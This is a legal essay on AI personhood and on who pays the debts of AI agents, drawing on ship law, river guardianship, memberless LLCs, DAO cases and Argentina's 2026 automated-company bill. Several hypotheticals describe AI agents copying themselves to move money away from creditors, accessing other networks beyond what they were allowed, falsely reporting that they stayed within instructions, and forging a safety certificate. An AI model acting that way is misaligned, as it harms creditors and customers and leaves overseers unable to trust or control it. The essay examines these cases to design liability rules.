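In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and three colleagues use the law of ships to argue for a limited kind of AI personhood. They imagine an AI agent that pays its own bills and harms somebody years after its owner has died. There is no person to sue, so they suggest treating the agent as courts treat a ship. A court could seize the agent's working capital or "arrest" its core software.

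Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of obligations, both those an agent owes to others and those others owe to it, which a society can divide up as it finds useful. They do not ask whether the agent is conscious or rational. They take the idea from research on common property by the political economists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that a person can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. Similarly, an AI agent could make contracts and face penalties without having a vote. This resembles Kurki's bundle theory, but they put more weight on how freely societies can rearrange the parts.

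The obvious alternative is to require every AI agent to have a human or company responsible for it. The objections are that the owner may die, hide behind shell companies, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The last objection is the weakest, because a legislature can make owners liable whether or not they foresaw the harm. Hidden owners are a serious problem, but people who ignore a rule requiring a responsible person would probably also ignore a rule requiring the agent to register.

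Their proposal is strongest when the owner has died. Even then, the law could treat the manager's position as an office and have a court fill it, as Indian courts do when a deity's manager dies or disappears. A new manager could sell the business, pay its debts and switch off the software. The agent would need to be a legal person, or its money a separate fund, but no arrest would be needed.

### What a marshal could arrest

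The comparison with ships becomes harder when a creditor tries to enforce a judgment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Admiralty and Maritime* explains that, apart from ships, the action in rem generally covers only cargo and freight, the money owed for carrying it. It may not cover even a ship's fuel. A court is therefore unlikely to extend the action to software without a statute, and the statute would have to specify what the court could seize.

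| Asset | Where it is | What a creditor would get | If the agent copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software and its stored memory | On any server that holds a copy | Usually little | Other copies carry on |
| Rented servers | In a data centre | Nothing, because they belong to the cloud company | The copy rents others |
| Cryptocurrency in the agent's own wallet | On a network with no single location | Its full value, if the court can get the key | The agent can send the money to the copy |
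| Money that an exchange or bank holds for it | Wherever the exchange or bank is | Its full value | The money stays where it is |
| A registered licence to trade | Wherever the register is | Only what a buyer would pay for it | The copy needs its own licence |

Arresting the software would stop only one copy. A ship is worth money because somebody else can use it, but the agent may be mostly code that anybody can download. Its customer list or web address might be worth something. American law already lets a trademark owner who cannot find or sue the holder of a web address bring a claim against the address itself, in the place where the registry or registrar is located. The court can cancel the address or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it does not award money.

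An agent can most easily escape arrest by copying itself when it controls its own wallet. If it owes a packaging supplier $20,000 and has $15,000, it can send the money to a copy before the supplier gets to court. The supplier may be able to trace the payment on a public blockchain and claim it from the copy, much as a lien follows a ship to its new owner. But if the copy has already spent the money on electricity, the power company should not have to return it. Ordinary trade would be impossible if anyone who received a payment could lose it to the payer's earlier creditors.

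Leibo and colleagues compare this problem to people closing an indebted company and starting the same business under a new name. They propose a compulsory register of AI agents. A court could seize an agent's registered title, which represents its right to trade. The companies that run the underlying AI models would refuse service to agents on a list of offenders, and a record of which agent created which would stop a sanctioned agent from starting afresh through a copy.

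This would make it harder for the copy to find customers, although an agent using a freely downloadable model would not need those companies' permission. This also would not get the packaging supplier paid. Taking away a debtor's licence can make payment less likely, since an agent that cannot trade has no income to pay with.

They also propose that agents hold registered capital or insurance, like a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, which would do more for creditors. If the agent had to deposit $25,000 with the registry before it could trade, the supplier could collect the $20,000 from there, wherever the software was and however many copies it had made. Similarly, once a ship has been released against security, the creditor no longer needs the ship.

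A shipowner gives security after an arrest to get the ship back. When an agent has lost its owner, there may be nobody who wants it back enough to pay, so the registry would need the deposit earlier, while there was still someone to provide it. The registry would also have to decide how much trade one deposit could support. If ten copies used the same registration and each owed $20,000, a $25,000 deposit would have to cover debts of $200,000. The registry could require a separate deposit for each copy if it could tell which copy had placed which order.

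## Rivers with human guardians

A New Zealand statute that made the Whanganui River a legal person received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, an Indian court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. All three rivers got human managers, whom river laws usually call guardians. The New Zealand statute is still in force, but the Supreme Court of India suspended the Indian order within four months, after a state government asked who would pay when the rivers flooded.

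### The Whanganui River's land and money

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled old claims by Māori tribes (iwi) against the Crown (the state). The Act uses the name Te Awa Tupua for the whole river from the mountains to the sea, including its "physical and metaphysical elements", and gives it "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Alexander and colleagues explain that in Māori belief nobody can own the river, so the Act protects it without making the iwi its owners.

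The river acts through an office called Te Pou Tupua, which two people hold together for three-year terms. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and the environment minister nominates the other. The guardians speak for the river, act as its landowner, run its fund and can take part in planning decisions that affect it. They must act in its interests and follow the four values in the Act, including that the river is one living whole.

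The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, but not the water, the fish, or the roads and structures. The guardians cannot sell, give away or mortgage this land. They can lease parts of it for less than 35 years. The ban on selling does not cover the gravel and sand that came with the land.

The river also holds a fund, Te Korotete, in its own name, and the guardians administer it. They must distribute the Crown's contribution as competitive grants. They have more freedom with investment income and donations from others, which they can spend on the costs of their own work.

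The two guardians are not personally liable for what they do in good faith and within their powers. Their office is responsible for the river's liabilities. A guardian who took a bribe to lease out the riverbed cheaply would lose this protection. The two nominators can jointly remove a guardian, the Auditor-General audits the office, and a minister presents its annual report to Parliament. Since 2022, guardians whose terms have expired have stayed on until they are reappointed or replaced, so a late appointment does not leave the river without a manager.

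### When the river cannot pay

Parliament also decided which debts would come with the land.

| Source of the claim | Who is liable under the Act |
|---|---|
| Contamination from the Crown's time as owner | The Crown |
| Structures and authorised activities that were there before the handover | The Crown, for its existing liabilities |
| Public access and navigation | Not the river, and the list of what the Crown keeps does not mention them |
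| New work that the guardians commission on the bed | The river |
| A guardian's acts in bad faith | The guardian has no immunity |

Suppose the guardians hire a contractor to move gravel and ignore a warning that this will shift the current. The riverbank collapses and a neighbour, Aroha, loses a packing shed worth $900,000. She has a good claim against the river, but she cannot force a sale of the riverbed. If the fund has $250,000 besides the Crown's contribution, she may collect that and still be owed $650,000. It is unclear whether a court would let her take the Crown's contribution, which the Act reserves for grants.

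In this case, the Act requires the guardians to notify the finance minister, the land information minister and the trustees who act for the Whanganui iwi. They must all consider one another's proposals, but the ministers and trustees do not have to help, so Aroha could remain unpaid. She at least knows from the start who her debtor is, what it owns and which claims belong to the Crown.

A statute for AI agents could copy the rule on old debts. For example, if Lena sold a batch of faulty batteries and moved her bicycle shop into a separate fund a week later, the buyers should still be able to sue her. The statute should not copy the ban on selling the main asset, which suits a riverbed only because the Act exists to preserve it.

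### The Ganges order and the flood question

The Indian case began in 2014 with a petition about illegal building on government land. As Ranjan notes in *Rivers in the Court*, the idea of rights for rivers did not come up in the petition or in the hearings up to December 2016. That month the High Court of Uttarakhand, the state where the Ganges and the Yamuna rise, banned mining in the bed of the Ganges and told the central government to set up a management board. Three months later the board still did not exist because the two state governments involved had not cooperated.

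In response, the judges declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries legal persons. Their judgment, reproduced in full in Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person* (2017), relies on the deity cases, including the Naskar tax case and the dispute over the two Bihar deities' farmland. Hindus worship the rivers, and the judges reasoned that the law may create a legal person to serve the needs and faith of society.

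The Uttarakhand judges gave the rivers the rights, duties and liabilities "of a living person", without saying which ones. They gave the rivers no land, money or income. They cited a 1972 ruling that a deity can sue as a pauper, but did not discuss what happens when someone sues a legal person that has no money.

The High Court named three guardians: the director of the national programme to clean the Ganges, Uttarakhand's chief secretary, who is its most senior civil servant, and its advocate general, who is its chief lawyer. The choice was odd, because in the same judgment the court called the state's conduct "a sign of non-governance" and ordered the chief secretary to cooperate. If the Ganges had sued Uttarakhand over illegal mining, the state's own lawyer would have represented the river. The Privy Council had avoided this problem for the Mullick idol by requiring a disinterested next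 friend. Ten days later the High Court extended legal personality to glaciers, lakes, forests and air. Bar & Bench reports that the guardians named this time included an environmental lawyer, M. C. Mehta.

Uttarakhand appealed against the first order. According to Bar & Bench, it argued that it was unclear who would have to compensate flood victims. HuffPost India (2017) reported that its petition asked whether victims could sue the chief secretary and whether the state would have to pay. It also pointed out that the rivers run through other states. On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court stayed the order, suspending it without deciding whether it was right.

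Suppose the Ganges floods and destroys Sunita's house and shop, worth three million rupees. Before the court order that made the river a legal person, she would have needed to find a person or public body at fault, such as a dam operator who opened the gates without warning. After the order, she could try suing the river itself, and the advocate general would defend it. If she won, the Ganges would owe her three million rupees but have no money to pay her.

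She would then seek compensation from the guardians. The order put them in the position of parents, and a parent can be liable for failing to control a child. Unlike the New Zealand Act, the order gave guardians no immunity for acts in good faith. The chief secretary could not pay for flood damage out of his salary, but he was a guardian only because of his job, so Sunita would argue that the state should pay for him. Either the judges had created a debtor with no assets, or they had exposed the state to claims of unknown size without a vote by its legislature.

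The fear of flood claims was somewhat exaggerated. A river cannot be careless, so a court would probably have asked whether a person had been. The state's argument is stronger where a guardian's two duties conflict. The order required the guardians to promote the rivers' health, which might mean removing an embankment to let the water spread over its old flood plain. If that flooded Sunita's shop, she could complain about a human decision, but the guardian could reply that the court had told him to put the river first. The guardians might also face claims for floods downstream in other states, where they had no power to build or remove anything.

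The order might also have helped the state avoid liability. If a victim had sued over a badly run dam, the state could have argued that the river was now the proper defendant. If the court had agreed, the victim would have been left with a claim against a river that had no assets to pay it.

Jolly and Menon (2021), in *Of Ebbs and Flows*, criticise the High Court for granting vague rights without enough attention to their legal consequences. They also note that the state government had welcomed legal personality for the rivers, even though it was appealing the decision. The government evidently objected to the cost.

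### River laws in 2026

No river with legal personality appears to have paid a claim. The Ganges may have come closest to doing so in May 2017, when it was the target of a legal notice, according to a report that Jolly and Menon cite. 360info (2023) was still discussing a lawsuit against Mother Earth over storm damage as a hypothetical, and observed that insurers or governments usually pay for such losses. In New Zealand, a public scheme compensates people for accidental injuries and bars most lawsuits over them, which removes many of the claims a river might otherwise face. The Whanganui procedure for unpaid debts therefore seems untested. The Hindu deities, whose creditors were collecting from temple rents in the nineteenth century, remain much better evidence that a manager can pay a legal person's debts.

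The Whanganui Act is secure in 2026. New Zealand's Parliament has amended it several times, most recently in August 2025, without changing the river's status. The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, a 2026 bill to settle further claims, has a clause on the Act's effect. In India, the Supreme Court had grouped the appeals against both Uttarakhand orders by December 2019 and does not seem to have decided them since. Ranjan expects the stay to last.

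Even so, other Indian judges have continued to make such declarations. The High Court of Punjab and Haryana declared a lake in Chandigarh a living person in 2020, and the Madras High Court did something similar for nature as a whole in 2022. The Atrato River in Colombia and the Magpie River in Quebec also have guardians. Ecuador's constitution has given rights to nature since 2008, but its courts have interpreted them inconsistently.

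### Whose wishes a guardian would follow

Alexander and colleagues doubt that the river model would suit advanced AI systems. They argue that the legal person in a river case is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, while the river remains an object. They compare this with a grandfather who runs an art supply business through a company. The company is separate from him, so a court can dissolve it but not him. He can control the company because he is already a legal person, whereas an AI system would have no right to control a company set up in its name.

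A legislature might try to fix this by requiring the company's officers to listen to the AI and comply with its requests. But according to Alexander and colleagues, the law does not regard objects as capable of speech, so a court would not recognize the AI as having requested anything. River guardians can draw on a community's long relationship with its river, but there is no such tradition for a new technology. If this is right, the law could not settle whose wishes the guardian should follow, because the AI's would not count and the company's would be whatever its officers decided.

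The Whanganui Act makes the river itself the legal person and creates an office to act for it. Their account is a little inaccurate in describing two governing bodies as the legal persons, but this does not weaken their argument, because a river still cannot give instructions.

The argument matters much less if the aim is only to hold assets and pay debts. Alexander and colleagues concede that it might not matter if the main purpose were to provide a defendant for victims of harm. They are mainly concerned with future robots that people may want to marry or free from servitude, and they would leave the AI systems of 2025 as objects. A supplier with an unpaid invoice wants to know whether there is money in the fund and whether the manager must pay it out. The Whanganui guardians follow the river's interests and the values in the Act, rather than the river's wishes.

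A manager can also use an AI agent's output without treating it as speech, just as river guardians can read a pollution sensor without treating the readings as the river's testimony. If an agent's log records that a supplier sent 40 broken heaters, the manager can inspect the heaters and refuse to pay. A statute could likewise make the fund liable for the agent's orders, as a vending machine's owner is bound by its sales.

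For creditors, a company or fund has two advantages over treating the AI itself as the person. First, as Alexander and colleagues point out, it avoids the problem of deciding which copy or version of a system is the same individual. The founding document can list the software whose orders the fund must pay for. Second, a court can disregard the company and pursue an operator who has emptied the fund. Alexander and colleagues object that because courts can disregard or dissolve a company, its rights are too weak for a being that deserves protection. For creditors, dissolution is dangerous only if it can happen before the company has paid its debts.

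The question of wishes returns when money is left over. Suppose an AI agent's operator has died without heirs, the manager has paid every debt, and $40,000 remains. One copy of the agent asks for more servers, and another asks the manager to give the money to charity. The manager has no legal reason to obey either. The Whanganui fund avoids this problem because it has a stated purpose, the health of the river. A statute on AI agents could send any surplus to the state or to a fund for people other agents had failed to pay.

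It is harder to avoid asking what the AI wants when somebody has promised it the money. Alexander and colleagues mention an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish donated to a charity chosen by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to see whether financial incentives could help with safety. A manager who held money on those terms would need to know what the AI had chosen, and the AI could not sue if the manager ignored its choice. The donor could solve much of this problem in the trust deed by defining the choice as a particular recorded output and naming an enforcer, as Rosa did for her dog.

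## Companies with no human in charge: United States law and Argentina's 2026 bill

Every ordinary company depends on people who are already legal persons, such as the grandfather who runs an art supply business through a company. The company owns its stock and owes its debts, but its directors and employees make the decisions and sign the papers. Shareholders can replace the directors or sue them on the company's behalf. If the company cannot pay its debts, an outsider called a liquidator takes over to sell its assets and pay its creditors, and can also sue the directors.

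Courts look to a company's human managers when they need to know whether the company was at fault. In 1915 the House of Lords decided *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum*, about a ship that had gone to sea with defective boilers, run aground and burned with its cargo of benzine. A statute excused shipowners from paying for fires that happened without their own fault. Lord Haldane wrote that a corporation is an abstraction, with no mind or body of its own, so the judges had to find the person who was its directing mind. They identified Mr Lennard, a director who managed the ship and had given no evidence to clear himself, and the company had to pay.

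The judges could not have done this with a company that nobody ran. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a corporation's directors must be human. But American states also offer a looser form, the limited liability company (LLC), which needs no directors. Its owners, called members, set the rules for running it in a contract called the operating agreement.

### Bayern's company without members

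Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, noticed that this freedom might let all the humans leave the company. He set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). Suppose Paul has an AI agent that designs and sells printed maps. Bayern's method has four steps.

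1. Paul forms Tern LLC by filing a short document with the state. He is its only member.
2. As the only member, he adopts an operating agreement.
3. The agreement commits Tern to doing whatever the software decides, within any limits Paul writes in. He transfers the software and $50,000 to Tern.
4. Paul withdraws, which leaves Tern without members.

According to Bayern, Tern is still a legal person. The software remains an object, but its decisions bind Tern because the agreement gives them that effect, much as a contract can tie a price to a published index. In practice, this lets the software own money, make contracts and sue, although no legislature has decided that software should be able to.

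The fourth step is the doubtful one, because under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern answers that this is only a default rule, since it is not on the act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot change. Paul can therefore write in Tern's operating agreement that the company will continue without members. If a court disagreed, he could form two companies and make each the only member of the other.

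Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, rejected the argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The statutes dissolve a company that has lost its members, and Scherer thinks courts would not let anyone use a gap in the wording to create a legal person that legislators never contemplated. The uniform act gives him some support because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is odd to rely on such an agreement when the company has no members. The 90 days are also obviously meant to give a dead owner's family time to find a successor. Delaware's statute is less favorable to Paul, since it dissolves an LLC without members unless somebody becomes a member within 90 days or another period set in the agreement.

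Scherer is probably right, though no court seems to have ruled on such a company. His answer is not bad for creditors, because dissolution does not cancel a company's debts. If Tern owes a printer $12,000 when the 90 days run out, it still owes the money after it dissolves. Somebody must then wind up the company by collecting its assets and paying its creditors before anyone else gets a share. The uniform act lets Paul's legal representative, or a person whom a court appoints, do that work, so the company would get a human manager just as it stopped trading.

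If Bayern is right and Tern survives, the printer still has a named debtor, whereas a supplier to Fagan's lost newsletter would have had nobody to sue. American states require an LLC to keep a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts lawsuits on its behalf. If nobody defends the case, the printer can get a default judgment and collect it from Tern's bank account, or ask a bankruptcy court to appoint a trustee. These remedies help only if there is money to recover. If the software kept the $50,000 in a wallet and had sent it to Paul the week before, the trustee could sue Paul to get it back, but would first have to discover the transfer, and Tern would have no member with a reason to complain about it.

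Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who has written mostly about bankruptcy, accepted Bayern's legal argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because having no human to arrest is the greatest advantage there. A company would give the software a name to trade under and hide that it was software.

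LoPucki relies on more than Bayern's fourth step. He argues that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company can move to another jurisdiction when one becomes strict. States compete for the fees companies pay, which discourages them from being strict. American states also do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not identify those that no human controls.

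Later events support the last point. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki's prediction about crime is more speculative. A criminal's AI agent can already hold money in a wallet without a company, and registering a company creates a record, an address for lawsuits and assets that a court may be able to freeze. A company matters more when the software deals with banks, landlords and others that ask for documents.

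### Wyoming's law and an organization that never registered

Some people had already tried to run businesses through software and votes. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its money and some of its rules in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its token holders vote on what it does, and the programs carry out the result. Many DAOs never registered as any kind of legal entity.

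In 2021 Wyoming became the first American state to create a legal form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), a special kind of LLC. Its articles must declare that it is a DAO, and its name must indicate this. It must also have a registered agent in the state and at least one member, so software cannot replace the owners. The original text let a DAO replace its managers with a smart contract by choosing to be "algorithmically managed", provided that somebody could still update the contract.

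The Wyoming legislature soon retreated a little, amending the law after comments from groups such as LexDAO (2022), a non-profit association of self-described legal engineers. Management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. A DAO dissolves if it approves no proposal and takes no action for a year. Unless the DAO's documents provide otherwise, members owe no duty of loyalty or care to it or to one another, only good faith in carrying out their agreement. That makes some sense for thousands of strangers who vote online, but it leaves a Wyoming DAO with nobody whose job is to look after its property, unless the members create such a role.

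A DAO that does not register avoids the burdens of registration but also goes without its protection. The founders of bZeroX, a small American company, discovered this. Their software let customers borrow to bet on cryptocurrency prices, which American law allows the general public to do only on registered exchanges. In August 2021 the founders handed control to the holders of a token. One founder explained that when regulators asked for compliance, the founders would be unable to do anything, because they had given it all to the community. The community later took the name Ooki DAO.

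In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. Because the DAO had no office or registered agent, the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, later told the agency to serve at least one identifiable token holder as well, and it served the founders.

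Orrick held that the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute and could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without registering. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned it from trading and ordered its website to shut. The lack of a defense weakens the judgment as a precedent, although several industry groups had argued against the CFTC earlier in the case.

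A private lawsuit over the same software matters more to creditors. In November 2021 a thief tricked one of the developers into giving up the keys and took about $55 million. Customers who said they had lost $1.7 million sued, and in March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the claim go ahead on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership. People who run a business together for profit form one without filing anything, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. Another California judge took a similar view of Lido DAO in 2024.

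Suppose a DAO owes its customers $1 million and has $100,000. If it is a general partnership, Ines, who holds one per cent of the tokens and helps run it, could be liable for the whole $900,000 shortfall, though she would have a right to contributions from the other partners. If the DAO had registered in Wyoming, she would lose the value of her tokens and the customers would lose $900,000. Registration gives creditors a clear defendant but usually prevents them from collecting from the DAO's members.

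### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government wants to go further than Wyoming. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons that human beings represent. On 4 June 2026, President Javier Milei announced a "non-human corporation" in the Financial Times. AI agents or robots would operate it, and human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

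Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace the companies law of 1972. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes two new provisions. A company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees, could register as such and would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create the Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company, a form for DAOs. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators that the automated company is a subtype of the ordinary corporation, run by software or robots, and that AI would manage the decentralized company and could hire humans for particular tasks. Convergencia Latina also reported him saying "we don't know" whether this will work.

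The rules for the DAO form are much less radical than his description. A DAO's administrators must be human, and the public register records their appointment and departure. The founding document must name a promoter, the person who signs it and sets the organization up. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) adds that a DAO needs a human legal representative to act for it wherever the law requires a person's signature, and a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply. Only people who have proved their identity can hold its tokens.

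The organization pays its debts from its own assets, including compensation for harm that its software causes. An administrator pays for harm that he causes intentionally, by abusing his powers, or by breaking the law, the articles or his instructions. The promoter is jointly liable for debts from the setting-up period until the organization is properly registered and takes them over. Critics quoted by The Next Web doubt that the promoter's unlimited liability will mean much once software is making the decisions. Since that liability ends at registration, it may end before the organization has any customers.

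Suppose such an organization sells heaters, and its software generates a fake safety certificate for them. The heaters cause $200,000 of damage, and the organization has $30,000. The human administrator knew nothing about the certificate. Unless the victims can show that he broke a legal duty, for example by ignoring complaints, they can collect only the $30,000, even though everyone can see that he signed for the organization.

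The bill also dissolves a DAO if it permanently loses access to its software through no fault of its members. This is sensible because an organization that cannot act should not go on owing money. But if the DAO's funds are in a wallet whose key is also lost, there will be nothing to distribute when it is wound up. The bill would protect creditors better if it required someone independent to keep a spare key.

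It is less clear who would own or answer for an automated company of the ordinary type. The Next Web reports that a director who configures or supervises the company's AI system would remain answerable for what the system does, and that the company could have no shareholders. A company without shareholders fits awkwardly with the national executive's preliminary draft of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional 2026), whose first article defines a company as one or more persons who undertake to contribute to it, share in its benefits and bear its losses. An AI agent is not a person in Argentine law, so it could not give that undertaking. A company whose only shareholder was another company would meet the definition. This arrangement is a version of Bayern's pair of companies that own each other.

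### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates a gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, and Harari answered that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

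Others objected on moral grounds. ECIJA's *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* (2026) excerpts an article by Mauricio París, who wrote that giving full legal personality to things without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer surrenders the law to technology. Ordinary companies also lack these qualities. París's call for protection against abuses of power is stronger, because an ordinary company has people inside it who can refuse an order or go to prison for obeying it.

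Milei replied on 18 June in an official communiqué, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación 2026). He argues that legal personality lets an organization have a net worth and gathers its legal relations in one place. If companies run by AI are riskier than others, he says, it matters even more to know which assets belong to them. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have a net worth to claim against than no protection. He adds that the Dutch company could do what it did because the state had lent it armies and the power to make treaties, whereas a court could dissolve an automated company or seize its property.

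The point about the Dutch company is fair. The argument about net worth is right for an AI agent that has lost its owner, because the alternative to a named company is then nothing. But most AI agents have an operator. If Diego runs the heater shop in his own name and the software cheats customers, he owes them the full $200,000 and may lose his flat. If he runs it through an automated company with $30,000, they share $30,000. So the company's net worth should be compared with Diego's, and those customers are worse off with the named company. Milei in effect conceded this in his June article when he called limited liability a precondition for businesses whose AI systems use their own judgment in unpredictable settings. That may be a good reason for the bill, but it concerns investors rather than customers.

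Milei also argues that Harari contradicts himself by claiming both that an AI cannot be deterred, because it cannot go to prison, and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would be its death. Milei infers that AI companies would be more careful than human ones. An AI agent probably would not care about its company's survival unless its training or instructions gave it that goal. If it did care, it could try to survive by obeying the law, but it could also move the money to a second company before creditors could collect, as human debtors who fear bankruptcy often do.

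### The August retreat and a rival bill

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's general legislation committee on 24 June, telling senators there was no reason to think that companies with no human in charge would be less safe (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The senators had doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, and the meeting ended without a committee report (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*).

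Within ten days the government had given up the idea of a company with no human behind it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, told the committee that the new text would require a responsible party for every automated company. At one point she spoke of firmly establishing responsibility through physical persons, but she also said that the administrative body would include at least a legal person competent to control the automated systems.

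If a company can be the responsible party, Diego could form a second one with $1,000 in it and appoint it. The heater customers would then have two defendants with $31,000 between them. A corporate manager is useful to creditors if it resembles the licensed trust company that ran Lena's bicycle shop, with a regulator, a reputation and money of its own, and the new text would have to require this.

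The bill was still in committee on 20 August, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by December 2026. The ordinary session of Congress ended on 30 November, so Congress can't take up the bill until March 2027 unless the president extends the session or calls an extraordinary one. For now, an Argentine AI agent's debts belong to its operator or to an ordinary company.

In the Chamber of Deputies, Marcela Pagano has proposed a rival bill, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), with the slogan "Argentina in 24 hours, but without ghost companies". It too would give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, and it would let low-risk companies register within 24 working hours.

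| | Government: automated company | Government: DAO form | Pagano: automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | AI agents or algorithms; since August, the government plans to add a responsible party | Software, with registered human administrators | AI or algorithms, with a responsible human living in Argentina |
| Who pays | The company, and perhaps a director who supervised the AI | The organization; the promoter for debts before registration; an administrator for his own misconduct | The company; sometimes the responsible human, the directors and the members |
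| What an outsider can check | The word "Automated" in the name | Administrators, the promoter's details and publicly verifiable accounts | The company's officers and real owners on a free public file |

The best idea in Pagano's bill is its rule for vacancies in the post of responsible human. If the responsible human leaves and the company names no successor within 30 days, limited liability stops for debts that arise during the vacancy. The directors, and any members who consented to or tolerated the vacancy, owe those debts personally. Once the company fills the post, limited liability returns for later debts only.

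Suppose the responsible person of a camping shop resigns on 1 March. The shop's software orders $20,000 of tents on 10 March and $30,000 of stoves on 15 April, and the owners appoint a successor on 1 May. The suppliers can pursue the directors and the owners for the stoves. The wording seems to cover the tents too, since that debt also arose during the vacancy. If the owners had appointed somebody on 25 March, the suppliers could claim only against the shop. The rule gives owners a strong reason to appoint a successor in time without harming creditors, whereas closing the company for lack of a manager would end the income that was to pay them. The rule has no effect when the owners and directors are all dead or untraceable, so the bill would need to have a court appoint someone in that case.

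The responsible human must also answer for the company's taxes, wages and obligations to consumers. Trade suppliers are not on this list, so the wholesaler who sold the tents would seem to have no claim on that person if the post was filled. Larger or riskier companies must insure against harm that their systems cause to others. Small businesses are exempt to spare them the expense, but a small automated shop is the most likely to be unable to compensate people harmed when its heaters catch fire.

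Pagano's provisions on DAOs come close to the rules the American judges reached on their own. A DAO that does not identify its real owners loses limited liability. If it operates anonymously, with no contact person and no identifiable owners, anyone who in fact governed it or benefited from it is liable without limit. The bill also applies Argentina's bankruptcy law to automated companies and DAOs, and requires that the wallets and keys needed for a liquidation be traceable and available. It leaves the method to later rules, though a liquidator would have little power to recover assets if only the software controlled the key.

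### Could an AI be the manager?

All these laws keep a human or a company in the manager's role, at least on paper. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee 2026), the American law professor Robert Rhee asks whether an AI could fill that role. Rhee starts from the premise that no person or autonomous thing should run a firm unless the law can hold them to duties. An AI therefore cannot be a manager if it cannot meet a manager's core legal duty, the conduct that the law demands of those with power over other people's interests. Rhee argues that to qualify, an AI would first have to be capable of being a legal person.

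Software may well do what the duty requires, and could record its reasons for every sale more fully than most directors do. But, like Baeyaert's software trustee, it could not pay for a breach. If it sold the company's $40,000 van for $20,000, the company would bear the loss, and its creditors after it.

Giving the AI manager its own fund or an insurance bond to pay for its mistakes would bring a human or a company back into the manager's role, because someone else would have to provide the money and would want to supervise the AI. American LLC law already allows a simpler arrangement, in which a company is the manager, uses whatever software it likes and pays for the software's mistakes.

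Rhee's safeguards rely on the owners to write duties of loyalty and care into a contract, keep certain decisions for themselves, monitor the AI closely and reserve the power to remove it. The risk of having to pay third parties gives the owners a reason to monitor it. Bayern's memberless company would have nobody to do any of this. An automated company with limited liability would have owners, but one who has put in $5,000 can lose only that amount however badly the AI behaves, and may reasonably decide that daily monitoring is not worth the trouble.

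## The algorithmic corporation: humans own it, AI agents run it

An owner who did want to monitor the software every day would need to know which software to watch. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI model speed up a slow internet connection. The model makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a second company's AI and work alongside many cheap agents that run on a third company's model. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because it has been getting online through other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. By then the cheap agents no longer exist. The remaining systems all report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the copy named in the log.

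Before anyone can decide who is liable, they have to work out how many AI agents were involved and which of them acted. An agent can copy itself exactly, and the two then have equal claims to be the original. It can work in a group whose members run on different companies' models. Its model, instructions and memory can all be replaced within a year. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its code, and two agents with different goals may behave alike.

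### Two kinds of identity

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, divide the problem in two. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who is behind an account. Even honest users have some reason to resist this, since they might be liable for anything their agents do. Hiding is also easy, because starting another copy of an AI model takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity.

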